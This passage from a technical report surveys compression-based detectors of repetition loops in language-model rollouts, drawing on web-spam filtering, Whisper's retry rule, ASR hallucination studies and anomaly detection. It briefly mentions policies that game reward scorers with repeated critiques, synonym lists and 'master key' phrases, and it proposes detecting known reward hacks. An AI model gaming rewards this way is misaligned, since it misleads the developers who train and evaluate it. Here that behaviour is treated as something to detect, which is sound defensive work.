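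Compression level matters less for loops than for ordinary text. In zlib, it mainly controls how many earlier candidates the program checks for a match. In a loop, the most recent candidate is a perfect match, so even the fastest level finds it. In prose, a longer search finds somewhat better matches, and the ratio can fall by several hundredths. Developers should choose a compression level and keep it before they set a threshold, because changing the level shifts the gap between prose and loops.

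Short texts have high ratios whatever they contain, because the fixed overhead is a large share of the total and there is little earlier text to copy. The sentence "The answer is seven." makes this easy to see. Counting each copy as 21 characters, zlib should need roughly these sizes:

| Copies | Original bytes | Compressed bytes | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 42 | 31 | 0.74 |
| 10 | 210 | 31 | 0.15 |
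| 100 | 2,100 | 46 | 0.02 |

Ten copies take no more space than two, yet an alarm set at 0.10 would ignore both.

Text length also affects compression ratios in larger samples. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) joined 500 news articles into one file and compressed it with gzip, then did the same with the first three sentences of each article and with short human-written summaries. Converted to compressed size over original size, the ratios are 0.38 for the articles (452 words on average), 0.42 for the opening sentences (76 words) and 0.44 for the summaries (52 words). The paper warns against comparing these scores when lengths differ, and cuts all the texts to the length of the shortest as a crude remedy. For rollouts, the equivalent is to compress pieces of a fixed size.

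### Which stretch of text to compress

The compression ratio of a whole output can hide a long loop. If an output contains 24,000 characters of ordinary reasoning with a ratio of 0.40 and a 6,000-character loop with a ratio of 0.01, its overall ratio is 0.32, which is what gzip achieves on Wikipedia.

Compressing only the last 6,000 characters gives a ratio of 0.01 if the loop runs to the end, which is why tail scoring suited the runaway loops that Luo and colleagues monitored. Tail scoring also works when a one-line answer follows the loop. But if the model recovers and writes another 1,500 characters of normal text, the tail's ratio rises to 0.11, and after 6,000 characters the tail no longer contains any of the loop.

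The alternative is to cut the output into chunks and look at the lowest ratio, as Washbourne and colleagues do with ZAYA1. This finds a loop anywhere in the output and shows where it is. A chunk boundary can still fall in the middle of the loop, leaving two chunks that are each half ordinary text, with ratios of about 0.2. Overlapping chunks reduce that problem. If a new 6,000-character chunk starts every 3,000 characters, one will contain at least three quarters of the 6,000-character loop.

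Compressing chunks separately also misses repetition between them. If a model repeats a 4,000-character argument, each 6,000-character chunk contains the argument one and a half times, so its ratio is about 0.27, which is low for prose but well above the threshold for a loop alarm. A compressor that still had the previous chunk in its window would encode nearly all of the new one as copies of earlier text. The developer can measure how much the second chunk adds by compressing the two together and subtracting the compressed size of the first.

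### Compressing an output together with other text

The same subtraction works with any earlier text. Let C(x) be the compressed size of x. The extra cost of an output y after a context x is

C(xy) − C(x)

where xy is the two texts joined together. With the prompt as the context, this catches an output that merely copies the question back. Such an output can have a perfectly normal ratio on its own. With earlier answers from the same batch as the context, it catches a policy that has started to give one stock answer to every prompt. A low cost isn't proof of a fault in either case, since a user may have asked for a quotation or a lightly corrected version of the prompt.

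Researchers who want to compare two texts on an equal footing usually turn to the *normalized compression distance*, or NCD:

NCD(x, y) = (C(xy) − min{C(x), C(y)}) / max{C(x), C(y)}

The result is near 0 when one text helps the compressor with nearly all of the other, and near 1 when the texts share nothing the compressor can use. Hurwitz and colleagues illustrate this with short strings and made-up sizes. "ababa" and "babab" compress to 4 bytes each and 5 bytes together, so their distance is (5 − 4)/4, or 0.25. "ababa" and "abcefg" compress to 4 and 5 bytes separately and 8 bytes together, so their distance is (8 − 4)/5, or 0.80.

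*Normalized Information Distance* (2008) derives the formula from a distance defined with Kolmogorov complexity. No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity, so the paper replaces it with the output sizes of a real compressor. How good the approximation is depends on the compressor.

NCD is often the wrong choice for comparing an output with its prompt, because it divides by the larger of the two compressed sizes. Suppose a long prompt compresses to 3,000 bytes, and a short output copied from it compresses to 200 on its own. Together they compress to 3,010 bytes. The NCD is (3,010 − 200)/3,000, or 0.94, which suggests unrelated texts. Subtracting the prompt's compressed size from the combined size gives 10 bytes of new material, compared with 200 for the output alone. NCD is better suited to comparing two answers of similar length.

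A compressor can find shared passages only if they are within its reach. *Normalized Information Distance* puts the maximum usable length at 32 kilobytes for gzip and 450 kilobytes for bzip2, another common compressor, and sets no limit for PPMZ, which predicts each symbol from the ones before it. A good test of a compressor is to measure the distance from a text to itself, which should be almost zero. *Information Distance* (2012) ran this test on mitochondrial DNA from several species. PPMZ gave 0.002 to 0.006, while gzip gave between 0.5 and 1. The paper cites window size and the quality of the compressor as reasons. Gzip's limited search is probably another. DNA has only four letters and so only 64 different three-letter strings, which means gzip finds many poor matches and may stop searching before it reaches the real copy. The paper found that gzip worked well for books.

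The window also limits checks on a whole batch. If each output has 10,000 characters and a developer joins 64 of them into one file, gzip can compare each output with only the about three outputs before it. Measuring NCD for every pair avoids this limit but takes 2,016 comparisons. A language model isn't an obvious replacement for gzip here. Hurwitz and colleagues warn that language models compress text well but give unpredictable results when used for NCD, probably because two unrelated texts joined together are unlike anything in their training data.

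### Code length under a language model

A language model can measure a single output directly by the code length it assigns to the text. Researchers usually report this as *perplexity*, which is 2 raised to the average number of bits per token. A perplexity of 32 corresponds to 5 bits per token, equivalent to choosing among 32 equally likely tokens at every step.

Perplexity and gzip can give opposite results about which of two texts is more repetitive. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) compared texts by people with texts by language models. The average gzip ratio was 0.541 for the human texts and 0.587 for the machine texts, so the human texts were more repetitive by that measure. But the machine texts were more predictable to GPT-2, an early language model, which had a perplexity of 30.2 on them and 40.0 on the human texts, or about 4.9 and 5.3 bits per token.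 The gap in gzip ratios is hardly larger than the spread within each group, which was 0.03 to 0.04. Even so, the two results could both be right, because a text can rarely repeat a phrase and still always use the expected word.

The developer also has to choose which model supplies the probabilities. Training code usually records the policy's own probabilities, so using them takes almost no extra computation. A rule for cutting off generation in MiniMax-M1, a reasoning model, relies on them. But as training makes the policy's habitual outputs more probable, code length falls for good and bad answers alike. A frozen copy of the starting model gives a steadier measure but requires another pass over every output. With either model, a correct copy of a table in the prompt will have a code length near zero.

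*Nougat* (Blecher, Cucurull and colleagues, 2023) describes a model that converts pictures of scientific pages into text and that fell into repetition on 1.5 per cent of test pages. To detect this, the researchers took the highest *logit* for each token, which is the raw score that the model turns into a probability. They computed how much this score varied within a sliding window of 15 tokens, and then how much that variation itself changed from a given point to the end of the page. If the result dropped below 6.75 and stayed there, they counted the page as repetitive. To stop generation early, they applied the same test to the last 200 tokens with half the threshold. The method detects logits that have become monotonous, whether they are high or low, so it doesn't need a fixed cut-off on probability. The 6.75 threshold suits the scale of one model's logits, so another model would need its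 own.

### Why a model grows surer as a loop continues

Repetition makes further repetition more likely. In *Learning to Break the Loop*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) gave a model with 750 million parameters a sentence repeated up to 100 times and recorded the probability of each token in each copy. More than 90 per cent of the tokens were more probable in the second copy than in the first, and the probabilities kept rising with further copies until they reached a ceiling. This happened even when the "sentence" was a string of random tokens, though probabilities rose faster and further for sentences that were more probable to begin with. Only about 0.02 per cent of sentences in the model's Wikipedia training text directly repeat the one before, so the model had not learned this from similar repetition in that text. Xu and colleagues suggest that it had learned a shortcut of copying whatever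 followed the last few words when they occurred earlier.

Pipis and colleagues observed the same growing confidence in current reasoning models and reproduced it in a small one, which they trained to find its way through a network of points. At one junction, five paths led onwards, and only one was right. In the training examples, the walker took the right path 70 per cent of the time and went back to the start 30 per cent of the time. The model could not learn which path was right, so one would expect it to split the 70 per cent evenly, giving each path 14 per cent. Going back then becomes the most probable move, and a model that always makes the most probable move keeps returning to the start.

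In this setting, the probability of going back stayed roughly constant however long the circling lasted. When the researchers replaced one training example in a thousand with a walk that only circled, the probability climbed towards 1 as the loop continued. A tiny amount of repetitive text in the training data might therefore be enough to produce the same effect in a large model.

A language model and LZ77 therefore respond to a loop at different speeds. LZ77 reaches its full compression on the second copy, which in the worked example takes under 10 bits, down from 360 for the first copy of the 20-token passage. A language model may need several copies. If it gives the repeated tokens a probability of 0.3 in the second copy, 0.9 in the fifth and 0.99 in the tenth, those copies take about 35, 3 and 0.3 bits. The language model's code can be shorter in the long run, but a detection rule that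 requires very high probabilities will trigger later.

### Loops that change their wording

LZ77 depends on exact copies, so small changes can add many bits to the compressed size. Suppose one token in the middle of the 20-token passage is new each time the passage repeats. Each repetition then needs an 18-bit literal for the new token and a copy of just under 10 bits for the 19 tokens between one new token and the next. The ratio for 1,000 tokens rises from 0.02 to 0.10. If every fourth token is new, it reaches 0.38. A loop that repeats the same thought in entirely different words compresses no better than any other text.

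Models do write such loops. Blecher and colleagues saw their model alternate between two sentences while changing some words, and sometimes number the repetitions. In *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026) asked Google's Gemma 4 models for long factual lists. When listing the 88 constellations, one model got most of the first 47 entries right, then wrote "Volans" for all the rest while continuing to number them correctly. When the researchers allowed longer outputs, the larger models could write thousands of tokens revisiting one uncertain fact in new words each time.

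A language model may compress these better than LZ77 because it can learn to expect one of a few synonyms. In the earlier passage where every fourth token changes, if the model splits its probability equally among four words at each of those points and gives the other tokens a probability of 0.99, a repetition takes about 10 bits, compared with about 125 under LZSS. The ratio is then around 0.03.

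It is less certain that reworded loops are that predictable to real models. In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) studied loops in which reasoning models repeat whole statements. They grouped sentences into 200 clusters by the model's internal state for each one. The sentences were already cycling through the same few clusters before the text began to repeat word for word. The entropy of the next token fell towards zero only when the verbatim loop began. Shortly before that, the text had unusually many words such as "But" and "Wait", where the model's next-token entropy is high. A rule based on low code length could therefore miss the reworded phase and fire only once gzip would also detect the loop.

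A trace from Pipis and colleagues follows the same course. The model was pairing letters into two-letter words and repeatedly derived, with varied phrasing, that each word is a sorted pair. It later collapsed into repeating one sentence until the end. Duan and colleagues propose predicting such a collapse by monitoring the model's internal states for a lasting shift. A developer training a model has the necessary access to its activations, but this method takes much more work than calling zlib.

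### Counting repeats directly

Counting distinct words or n-grams requires no compressor and can be done directly on token IDs. The simplest such measure is the *type–token ratio*, the number of different tokens divided by the total. The 20-token loop scores 20/1,000, or 0.02. The ratio ignores order, so a loop and a random shuffle of its tokens score the same. It also falls with length, even in good writing, because any long text reuses common words. One remedy for the length effect is to average the ratio over short segments of equal length.

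Counting *n-grams*, sequences of n consecutive tokens, takes order into account. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* adds up the share of distinct sequences for lengths of one to four, so the maximum score is 4. The 500 news articles scored 2.64, and the loop would score 0.08. In that study, the gzip ratio was moderately to highly correlated with the other scores based on repeated words and phrases, so a developer who already uses gzip would learn little by adding them. The gzip ratio was only weakly correlated with Self-BLEU, which measures the overlap between pairs of outputs, so Self-BLEU can add information to a check on a whole batch.

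Rules for exact repeats are more specific. Pipis and colleagues count a response as looping if some 30-token sequence occurs at least 20 times. *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026) looks for a 10-token sequence that occurs three times within 100 tokens at equal spacing, after at least 50 tokens of normal text. Lazaridis and colleagues require a passage of 5 to 40 tokens to occur at least three times in a row at the end of the output. *ShortOPD* (2026), which retrains models after some of their parts are removed, takes the last 512 tokens and compares each with the token p places earlier, for every p from 1 to 10. Its rule requires only high agreement, so it tolerates an occasional changed token. It also works when the length limit cuts the output off mid-repetition.

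The numbers in these rules determine which loops the rules can detect. The table assumes an output that starts with normal text and ends with 50 exact copies of a passage.

| Rule | 5-token passage | 20-token passage | 60-token passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 tokens, 20 times (Pipis and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 10 tokens, 3 times within 100 (*Rewriting or Reweighting?*) | Yes | Yes | No |
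| 5 to 40 tokens, 3 times at the end (Lazaridis and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Periods of 1 to 10 tokens (*ShortOPD*) | Yes | No | No |

Zlib would compress all three loops to a few per cent of their size without anyone choosing a period in advance. But two of the rules can flag a loop after only three copies, while three copies of a short stretch barely change the compression ratio. The rules can also show which passage repeated and where, which helps whoever reviews the flag.

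Rules can allow for known variations. To catch lists like the one that ended in "Volans", Lazaridis and colleagues strip the numbering from each line and flag four identical lines in a row. By a rough hand count, zlib would give those 41 repeated entries a ratio of 0.2 to 0.3, partly because they total only about 450 characters. Human reviewers checked 81 outputs against the combined rules for repeated passages and repeated lines. About 88 per cent of the flagged outputs were loops, and the rules found about 82 per cent of the loops. With a sample this small, both figures could easily be several points off.

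Some detectors require two measures to agree. *LoopGuard* (2026) flags an output only if its type–token ratio and compression ratio are both low and its length is close to the limit, which was 2,500 tokens in its experiments. The length condition prevents it from flagging a short table or a song with a refrain. But it would also miss a maths solution that loops for 3,000 words, stops well before a larger limit, and is rewarded for its correct answer.

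## What compression has caught in spam, speech transcripts and anomaly detection

Researchers have used compression for longer in web search, email, speech recognition and anomaly detection than in reinforcement learning. Web search is the closest precedent because spammers, like a policy in training, produce text that raises a score computed by a program.

### Web pages written for a ranking

In the mid-2000s, some search engines ranked a page higher if it contained the search terms several times, so some site owners repeated the same content within a page. Ntoulas, Najork and colleagues (2006), in *Detecting Spam Web Pages through Content Analysis*, tested whether gzip could find such pages.

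The researchers started with about 105 million pages that Microsoft's MSN Search had collected in August 2004. They drew a random sample of 17,168 English pages and judged each by hand, counting a page as spam if its makers had built it to climb the search rankings without making it more useful to readers. They found that 2,364 pages, or 13.8 per cent, were spam.

The average page shrank by a factor of 2.11 under gzip, a compression ratio of about 0.47. The share of spam rose steadily with compressibility. Of the pages that shrank at least fourfold (a ratio of 0.25 or less), 70 per cent were spam, about five times the share in the whole sample. At higher levels of compression the share varied erratically, because few pages compressed so well.

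An average page has a compression ratio of about 0.24 if its whole content appears twice. The content would have to appear five times for the ratio to fall below 0.10, the threshold that Luo and colleagues used for rollouts. The fourfold threshold therefore catches much milder repetition, and 30 per cent of the pages that exceeded it were legitimate.

Most spam was not highly compressible. Ntoulas and colleagues report that 72 per cent of pages with a compression ratio of 0.24 or less were spam, but only about 1.5 per cent of all pages fell in this range. Spam pages in the range therefore made up about 1.1 per cent of all pages, while spam overall made up 13.8 per cent. A filter with that threshold would have found roughly 8 per cent of the spam.

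A lower threshold catches more spam. The researchers trained a decision tree, a program that sorts items by asking a series of threshold questions, and tested it on pages left out of its training. Using only the compression ratio, the tree caught 660 of the 2,364 spam pages, or 27.9 per cent. No other single feature did better. The tree missed the other 1,704 spam pages and wrongly flagged 364 legitimate ones, making 2,068 errors in total. About 64 per cent of its 1,024 flags were correct. Labelling every page legitimate would have produced 2,364 errors, so the tree reduced errors by only about one-eighth.

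The study's headline result, catching 86.2 per cent of spam, came from a detector that used many features besides compressibility. These were the length of the page and its title, the average word length, the share of text inside links, several measures of vocabulary, 20 checks for phrases such as "privacy policy", and eight features from earlier work. A single decision tree with all these features caught 82.1 per cent of the spam, and 84.2 per cent of the pages it flagged were spam. Ten trees voting together, each trained with extra weight on pages that earlier trees had misclassified, raised those figures to 86.2 and 91.1 per cent respectively. Ntoulas and colleagues don't give a result for the same detector without compressibility, so how much compressibility contributed is unknown.

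The other features were needed because many spammers did not repeat anything. Some filled pages with hundreds of different popular search terms. Others drew words at random from a dictionary, or joined words into strings such as "freemp3" to match searches typed without spaces. Such text compresses no better than ordinary prose, but random dictionary words include too few common ones like "the" and "of", and joined words raise the average word length. Every sampled page with an average word length of 10 letters was spam.

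One of these features is related to code length. For each page, the researchers looked up the frequency of its three-word sequences across the collection and averaged the negative logarithms of those frequencies. Spam was more frequent at both ends of this scale. The researchers suggest that very common sequences came from pages that repeated themselves, and very rare ones from random text. A low compression ratio identifies only the repetitive pages.

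The kind of spam that works depends on what the ranking counts. Copying a paragraph helps if the engine counts repeated search terms, and a long list of different words helps if any match brings in visitors. Rewards follow the same pattern. The critique scorer led to repeated critiques, and the emotion scorer led to lists of synonyms. A developer can often tell from the reward formula whether compression is likely to catch degenerate outputs.

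The web figures cover only spam that got past MSN Search's crawler, which discarded some spam and favoured well-connected pages. Cruder repetition may therefore have been more common on the web as a whole.

### Email and the comparison of two archives

Spam messages resemble one another, even though a single message often isn't repetitive. A filter can therefore keep an archive of spam and an archive of legitimate mail, measure how much a new message adds to the compressed size of each, and assign the message to the class with the smaller increase. This is the same quantity as the one measured for an output after its prompt. If a message adds 310 bytes to the compressed spam archive and 420 to the legitimate one, the filter labels it spam. Hurwitz and colleagues describe the general method, which Bratko and colleagues (2006) applied to email.

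Gzip is badly suited to spam filtering because its 32-kilobyte window holds only the last few messages of the archive. A statistical compressor can keep counts from the whole archive and use them to predict each character from the ones before it. Because it predicts characters rather than whole words, a disguised spelling such as "v1agra" affects only a few predictions, and the rest of the message still looks like spam.

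In their own experiments, Hurwitz and colleagues found compression-based classifiers competitive with conventional ones, and much better at recognising malware. But design changes, such as using a different compressor or changing how it receives context, altered accuracy by as much as 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1. A good result with one set-up is therefore little evidence of how well another will work.

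A developer could keep one archive of honest rollouts and one of known reward hacks, then compare how well a new output compresses after each. This would identify a familiar hack even if it contained no repetition, which the plain compression ratio cannot do. It would not help with new kinds of hack, and it might miss some known ones. For example, "Thought process:" takes few bits to encode after an archive of empty answers, but also after an archive of honest solutions that begin with the same words.

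### Whisper's retry rule

The best-known compression check on a model's own output is in speech recognition. Whisper, a model that OpenAI released in 2022, transcribes up to 30 seconds of audio at a time, writing one token after another. Like a language model, it can get stuck repeating the same text.

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, describe a rule for when to try again. Whisper first transcribes at *temperature* 0, which means that it always favours the most probable tokens. A higher temperature makes the choice more random. The program raises the temperature by 0.2 and transcribes the audio again if either of two things happens:

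- the average log probability of the tokens is below −1, equivalent to a typical token probability of about 0.37
- gzip shrinks the text by a factor of more than 2.4, which is a compression ratio below 0.42

It can repeat this until the temperature reaches 1.0, so a stretch of audio gets at most six attempts.

The two tests catch different failures. The first catches a model that is guessing at unclear words, because it gives those words low probabilities. Xu and colleagues found that a model in a loop usually gives its tokens high probabilities, so a loop can easily pass the first test and be caught only by the compression test.

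Whisper's limit of 0.42 works because its transcripts are short. Thirty seconds of speech is about 75 words, or 400 characters, and zlib would probably give such a text a ratio near 0.6. Longer passages of ordinary English usually have a ratio below 0.42, so the same limit would flag most normal answers in rollouts of 10,000 characters.

Short loops can still pass. In a 400-character transcript, a loop has to fill about a third of the text before the ratio drops below 0.42. The looping transcript "Welcome to the New York City City of New York City of New York" is only 62 characters long, and by a rough count zlib would give it a ratio of about 0.7.

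The original paper provides little evidence that the retry rule improves transcripts. Radford and colleagues added several techniques one after another and measured the *word error rate*, the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. The average over seven collections of long recordings started at 11.0 per cent and fell to 10.6 per cent with beam search, a method that tracks several candidate transcripts at once. Adding the retry rule did not change the error rate in any of the seven collections. Better silence detection then lowered the average to 10.2 per cent.

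Beam search may have already dealt with most loops, or one row of the table may be a copying mistake. Even a clear improvement would not have shown how much the compression test contributed, because the low-probability test triggers the same retries. Radford and colleagues say that their techniques together help significantly, but they list repeat loops and transcripts unrelated to the audio among the remaining errors.

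### Loops and invented phrases

Later studies show how often Whisper's errors are loops. Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025), in *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, ran it on recordings without speech, so any words in the transcripts were invented. Zolkepli (2026), in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, ran a similar test on clips in which a voice detector found no speech. For *HALAS* (2026), human annotators marked errors made by several speech recognition models. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, blanked out 30 per cent of the audio in recordings of speech and counted the extra words in the transcripts.

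| Study | Model | Invented text | Loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barański and colleagues | Whisper large-v3 | 40.3% of 301,317 recordings | 9.1% of the invented transcripts |
| Zolkepli | Whisper large-v3 | 99.9% of 4,421 clips | 0.8% of clips |
| *HALAS* | Several | 21.4% to 43.8% of recordings, depending on the model | 1.1% of recordings on average |
| Ginjala and colleagues | Whisper-small | 51,797 extra words | 86% of the extra words |
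| Ginjala and colleagues | Whisper large-v3 | 10,365 extra words | 35% of the extra words |
| Ginjala and colleagues | Qwen3-ASR-1.7B | 1,353 extra words | 3% of the extra words |

The percentages differ so much partly because the first three studies count transcripts and the last counts words. A single loop can add hundreds of words, while a typical invented phrase adds two or three, so loops can be rare among transcripts and still make up most of the unwanted text. The studies also used different audio and models. Qwen3-ASR, which connects an audio encoder to a pretrained language model, rarely looped under the same conditions that caused long repetitions in Whisper-small.

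When a recording contains no speech, Whisper mostly produces stock phrases. In the recordings that Barański and colleagues used, "thank you" made up 24.8 per cent of the invented transcripts and "thanks for watching" another 10.3 per cent. The researchers attribute such phrases to the video transcripts in Whisper's training data. Like the "master keys" that fooled verifiers, these phrases are so short that zlib makes them larger. "Thank you" grows from 9 bytes to about 17, so it passes the compression test.

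Longer inventions can also compress like normal text. Whisper large-v3 transcribed "perhaps you should just grow sea monkeys" as "perhaps we should just go and see what happens". No measure of the transcript alone would expose this error, because the sentence is good English. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala (2026) note in *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* that Whisper's built-in checks use only scores computed from its output. Even with its filter for silent audio on, large-v3 wrote text for 44.25 per cent of 800 clips of environmental sounds.

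A list of known phrases catches much of what compression misses, because models often hallucinate the same phrases. In *HALAS*, the ten most common phrases account for an average of 55 per cent of each model's hallucinations. Barański and colleagues combined such a list with a program that removes repeated text and tested them on speech they had padded with other sounds. The word error rate fell from 104.8 to 17.1 per cent. (It can exceed 100 per cent because extra words count as errors.) Removing the stretches without speech before transcription worked better, reducing the rate to 8.0 per cent, and using all three measures together reduced it to 6.5 per cent.

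About 80 per cent of the errors that the researchers detected in the padded speech involved a loop, compared with 9.1 per cent of the inventions in recordings without any speech. The true share in padded speech was probably lower, because the detector checked only for loops and listed phrases and so missed other inventions.

The same experiments cast some doubt on beam search as a cure for loops. With a single candidate, Barański and colleagues detected errors in 19.5 per cent of files, and 77.8 per cent of those errors involved loops. With five candidates, the figures were 28.2 and 53.8 per cent. So about 15 per cent of files had loops in both cases, and loops made up a smaller share of the errors with five candidates only because beam search added other errors.

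A few looping transcripts can greatly increase a speech model's overall error rate. Zolkepli tested a version of Whisper fine-tuned on Malay, which had a word error rate of 60.7 per cent on real Malaysian speech. Excluding the roughly 1 per cent of clips in which it wrote the same token at least six times in a row reduced the rate to 33.9 per cent. Loops could similarly distort training when a reward or penalty applies to every token, as in on-policy distillation, because one long loop can outweigh many short answers.

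None of these experiments tests Whisper's compression rule directly. Barański and colleagues kept the temperature at 0, and Zolkepli also switched off retries at higher temperatures. The results show which errors the rule might catch, but not how many it corrects. Some services run Whisper without the rule because vLLM, a popular program for serving models, has no setting for the compression threshold.

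### Speech that really repeats

When people repeat themselves, a correct transcript looks like a loop. If a crowd chants "Four more years!" 20 times in 30 seconds, the correct transcript has a compression ratio below 0.10, so Whisper rejects it and tries again at a higher temperature. Every later attempt that gets the chant right fails the same test, which pushes Whisper towards its most random setting.

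Zolkepli built a test for this from 1,440 clips in which a word or other unit repeats a known number of times. A model can fail by writing too many repeats or by leaving out speech. In at least 95 per cent of clips, Whisper large-v3 wrote no more repeats than the recording contained. Whisper turbo, a faster version, wrote at least 18 times as many repeats as the recording contained in its worst 5 per cent of clips. Two versions trained further on Malay wrote at least 55 and 73 times as many in theirs.

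One of the Malay versions also wrote nothing for 58.0 per cent of the clips. Its developers had trained it on noises with empty transcripts, and it had become much less likely to write words when nobody spoke. It did so for 9.3 per cent of Zolkepli's verified non-speech sounds, compared with 89.9 per cent for large-v3. A test set without real repetition would have shown this improvement but not the missing transcripts. For rollouts, an equivalent test of an alarm would include tables, song lyrics and repetitive code.

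Captioning systems have to allow for genuine repetition in speech and songs. *CAST* (Mishra, Bolla and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Warner Bros. Discovery uses to caption television programmes with Whisper. The system looks for a phrase of up to 15 words that occurs at least six times in a row, rather than using a compression ratio. It therefore doesn't flag a speaker who says "no no no". It sends songs to a different model, with instructions to keep every repetition the singer performs, including choruses.

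On 100 programmes lasting 60 hours in total, the system flagged 55 of 9,001 segments, or 0.61 per cent. Transcribing each flagged segment again in full at rising temperatures produced text that passed the check in 37 cases. Nobody labelled the segments by hand, so these numbers don't show how many flags were right or how many loops the system missed.

The right threshold for repetition depends on the material. *Temporal Taxation Compounds Under Post-Training Compression of Whisper Models* (2026) set its threshold after checking 100 recordings. Normal transcripts of these recordings contained up to five repetitions of a five-word sequence, because commands to voice assistants often contain deliberate repetition.

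### Finding the odd one out

Anomaly detection usually looks for text or data that compresses badly. *Categorical anomaly detection in heterogeneous data using minimum description length clustering* (2020) describes the standard method, which is to learn a model that compresses the whole dataset well, compute each item's size under that model, and inspect the items with the largest compressed sizes. The idea comes from the *minimum description length* principle, which prefers the model with the smallest combined length of its own description and the data encoded with it.

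Krimp applies this principle to collections of items such as shopping baskets. According to *The Minimum Description Length Principle for Pattern Mining* (2020), Siebes, Vreeken and van Leeuwen introduced the method in 2006. It builds a table of item combinations and gives common ones short codes. It considers candidate combinations one at a time and keeps each one only if it shortens the total encoding.

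Suppose 90 baskets contain bread and butter, and 10 contain nails and paint. With a separate code for each item, bread makes up 90 of the 200 items and takes 1.15 bits, while nails make up 10 and take 4.32 bits. The baskets then need 294 bits altogether. If Krimp adds a code for bread and butter together, the total falls to 95 bits, and a code for nails and paint brings it down to 47. (These totals leave out the small cost of describing the table.)

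Suppose a new basket contains bread and nails. Encoded item by item, it takes 5.5 bits, so it looks more normal than nails and paint, which take 8.6. Krimp has no code for bread with nails, so it must use the single-item codes, which no other basket needs. Adding one to every code's count, to avoid zero probabilities, brings the new basket to about 13.5 bits and nails with paint to only 3.3. Krimp therefore detects an unusual combination of fairly common items, which a simple item count would miss.

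*Role-based lateral movement detection with unsupervised learning* (2021) used Krimp to look for intruders moving from one computer to another within a network. In a 24-hour test on 125 systems, with the threshold set four standard deviations above the average, Krimp flagged 5 per cent of the samples, compared with 10 per cent for a method based on cluster frequencies. Fewer flags mean less work for analysts, but this comparison does not show which method would catch more intruders. Even 5 per cent is far more than the roughly one sample in 30,000 that would exceed the threshold if the scores followed a bell curve.

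Other detectors compare pieces of data directly. Keogh and colleagues (2004) proposed the *compression-based dissimilarity measure*, which Hurwitz and colleagues give as

CDM(x, y) = C(xy) / (C(x) + C(y))

If x and y are identical and the compressor works well, the joined text compresses to hardly more than the size of one compressed copy, so the measure is close to 1/2. If they share nothing, it is close to 1. Hurwitz and colleagues show that this measure and the normalized compression distance divide the same saving, C(x) + C(y) − C(xy), by different amounts, and that the two give very similar results in practice.

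Such comparisons are a poor way to find a loop inside a rollout. If a 6,000-character chunk of ordinary reasoning compresses to 2,400 bytes and a looping chunk of the same length to 60, the two joined together might take 2,450 bytes, for a dissimilarity of 2,450/2,460, or 0.996. Two ordinary chunks might take 4,600 bytes together, for a dissimilarity of 0.96. These two scores are close, whereas the compression ratios of the ordinary and looping chunks are far apart, at 0.40 and 0.01. If the loop fills most of the rollout, the ordinary chunk is the one that stands out as different.

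The standard method of flagging large compressed sizes does even worse on loops. Their code length under a language model is so short that they would rank among the most normal outputs.

### Correcting for simplicity in images

Image researchers ran into the same problem. In *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019) trained models on CIFAR10, a collection of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles. Such a model assigns a probability to every possible image. The models gave higher probabilities to photographs of house numbers than to the kind of photograph they were trained on, and even higher ones to images of a single flat colour, although one would expect unfamiliar kinds of image to get low probabilities.

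Each image consists of 3,072 numbers, three colour values at each of 1,024 points. For PixelCNN++, one of the models, the average code length was 2.21 bits per number for new CIFAR10 photographs, 1.19 for images of house numbers, 0.25 for flat colour and 8.22 for random noise.

Serrà and colleagues suspected that simplicity was the cause. To test this, they simplified noise by averaging neighbouring points over larger and larger blocks until only one colour was left. The probability rose at every step. For models trained on CIFAR10, compressed file size and the logarithm of the probability had a correlation below −0.9 across all the images, so either could be estimated fairly well from the other.

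Their solution is to subtract the compressed size:

S(x) = −log₂ p(x) − L(x)

Here p(x) is the probability the model assigns to the image x, L(x) is the image's size after lossless compression, and both terms are in bits per number. The score compares two code lengths and is high when a general-purpose compressor does nearly as well as the trained model, or better, which suggests that the image is unlike the model's training data.

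PixelCNN++ averages 2.21 bits per number for a CIFAR10 photograph and 0.25 for a flat colour. If a compressor needs 4 bits per number for the photograph and 0.02 for the flat colour, the photograph scores 2.21 − 4, or −1.79, and the flat colour scores 0.25 − 0.02, or +0.23. The flat colour now correctly looks more unusual.

The table gives results for Glow, the other model in the study. Each figure is the chance that a random unfamiliar image gets a higher score than a random CIFAR10 photograph. A perfect detector would get 1, and guessing would get 0.5. The compressed sizes use PNG, and the corrected scores use FLIF, a newer image format.

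| Unfamiliar images | Model's code length | Compressed size | Corrected score S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat colours | 0.024 | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.001 | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| House numbers | 0.083 | 0.077 | 0.950 |
| Faces (CelebA) | 0.621 | 0.414 | 0.863 |
| Photographs of other objects (CIFAR100) | 0.582 | 0.483 | 0.736 |
| Random noise | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

A result near 0 means the measure separates the two groups almost perfectly but in the wrong direction. A detector that flagged small files instead of large ones, as a low-ratio alarm does with text, would score 1.000 on flat colours and 0.923 on house numbers. But it would score 0 on random noise, which the corrected score handles equally well.

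The correction helps much less when the unfamiliar images are about as complex as the familiar ones. On CIFAR100, PixelCNN++ improved only from 0.526 to 0.535, barely better than guessing. On another collection of varied photographs, its score fell from 0.642 to 0.589. A method that trains a classifier with examples of unusual images reached 0.933 on CIFAR100.

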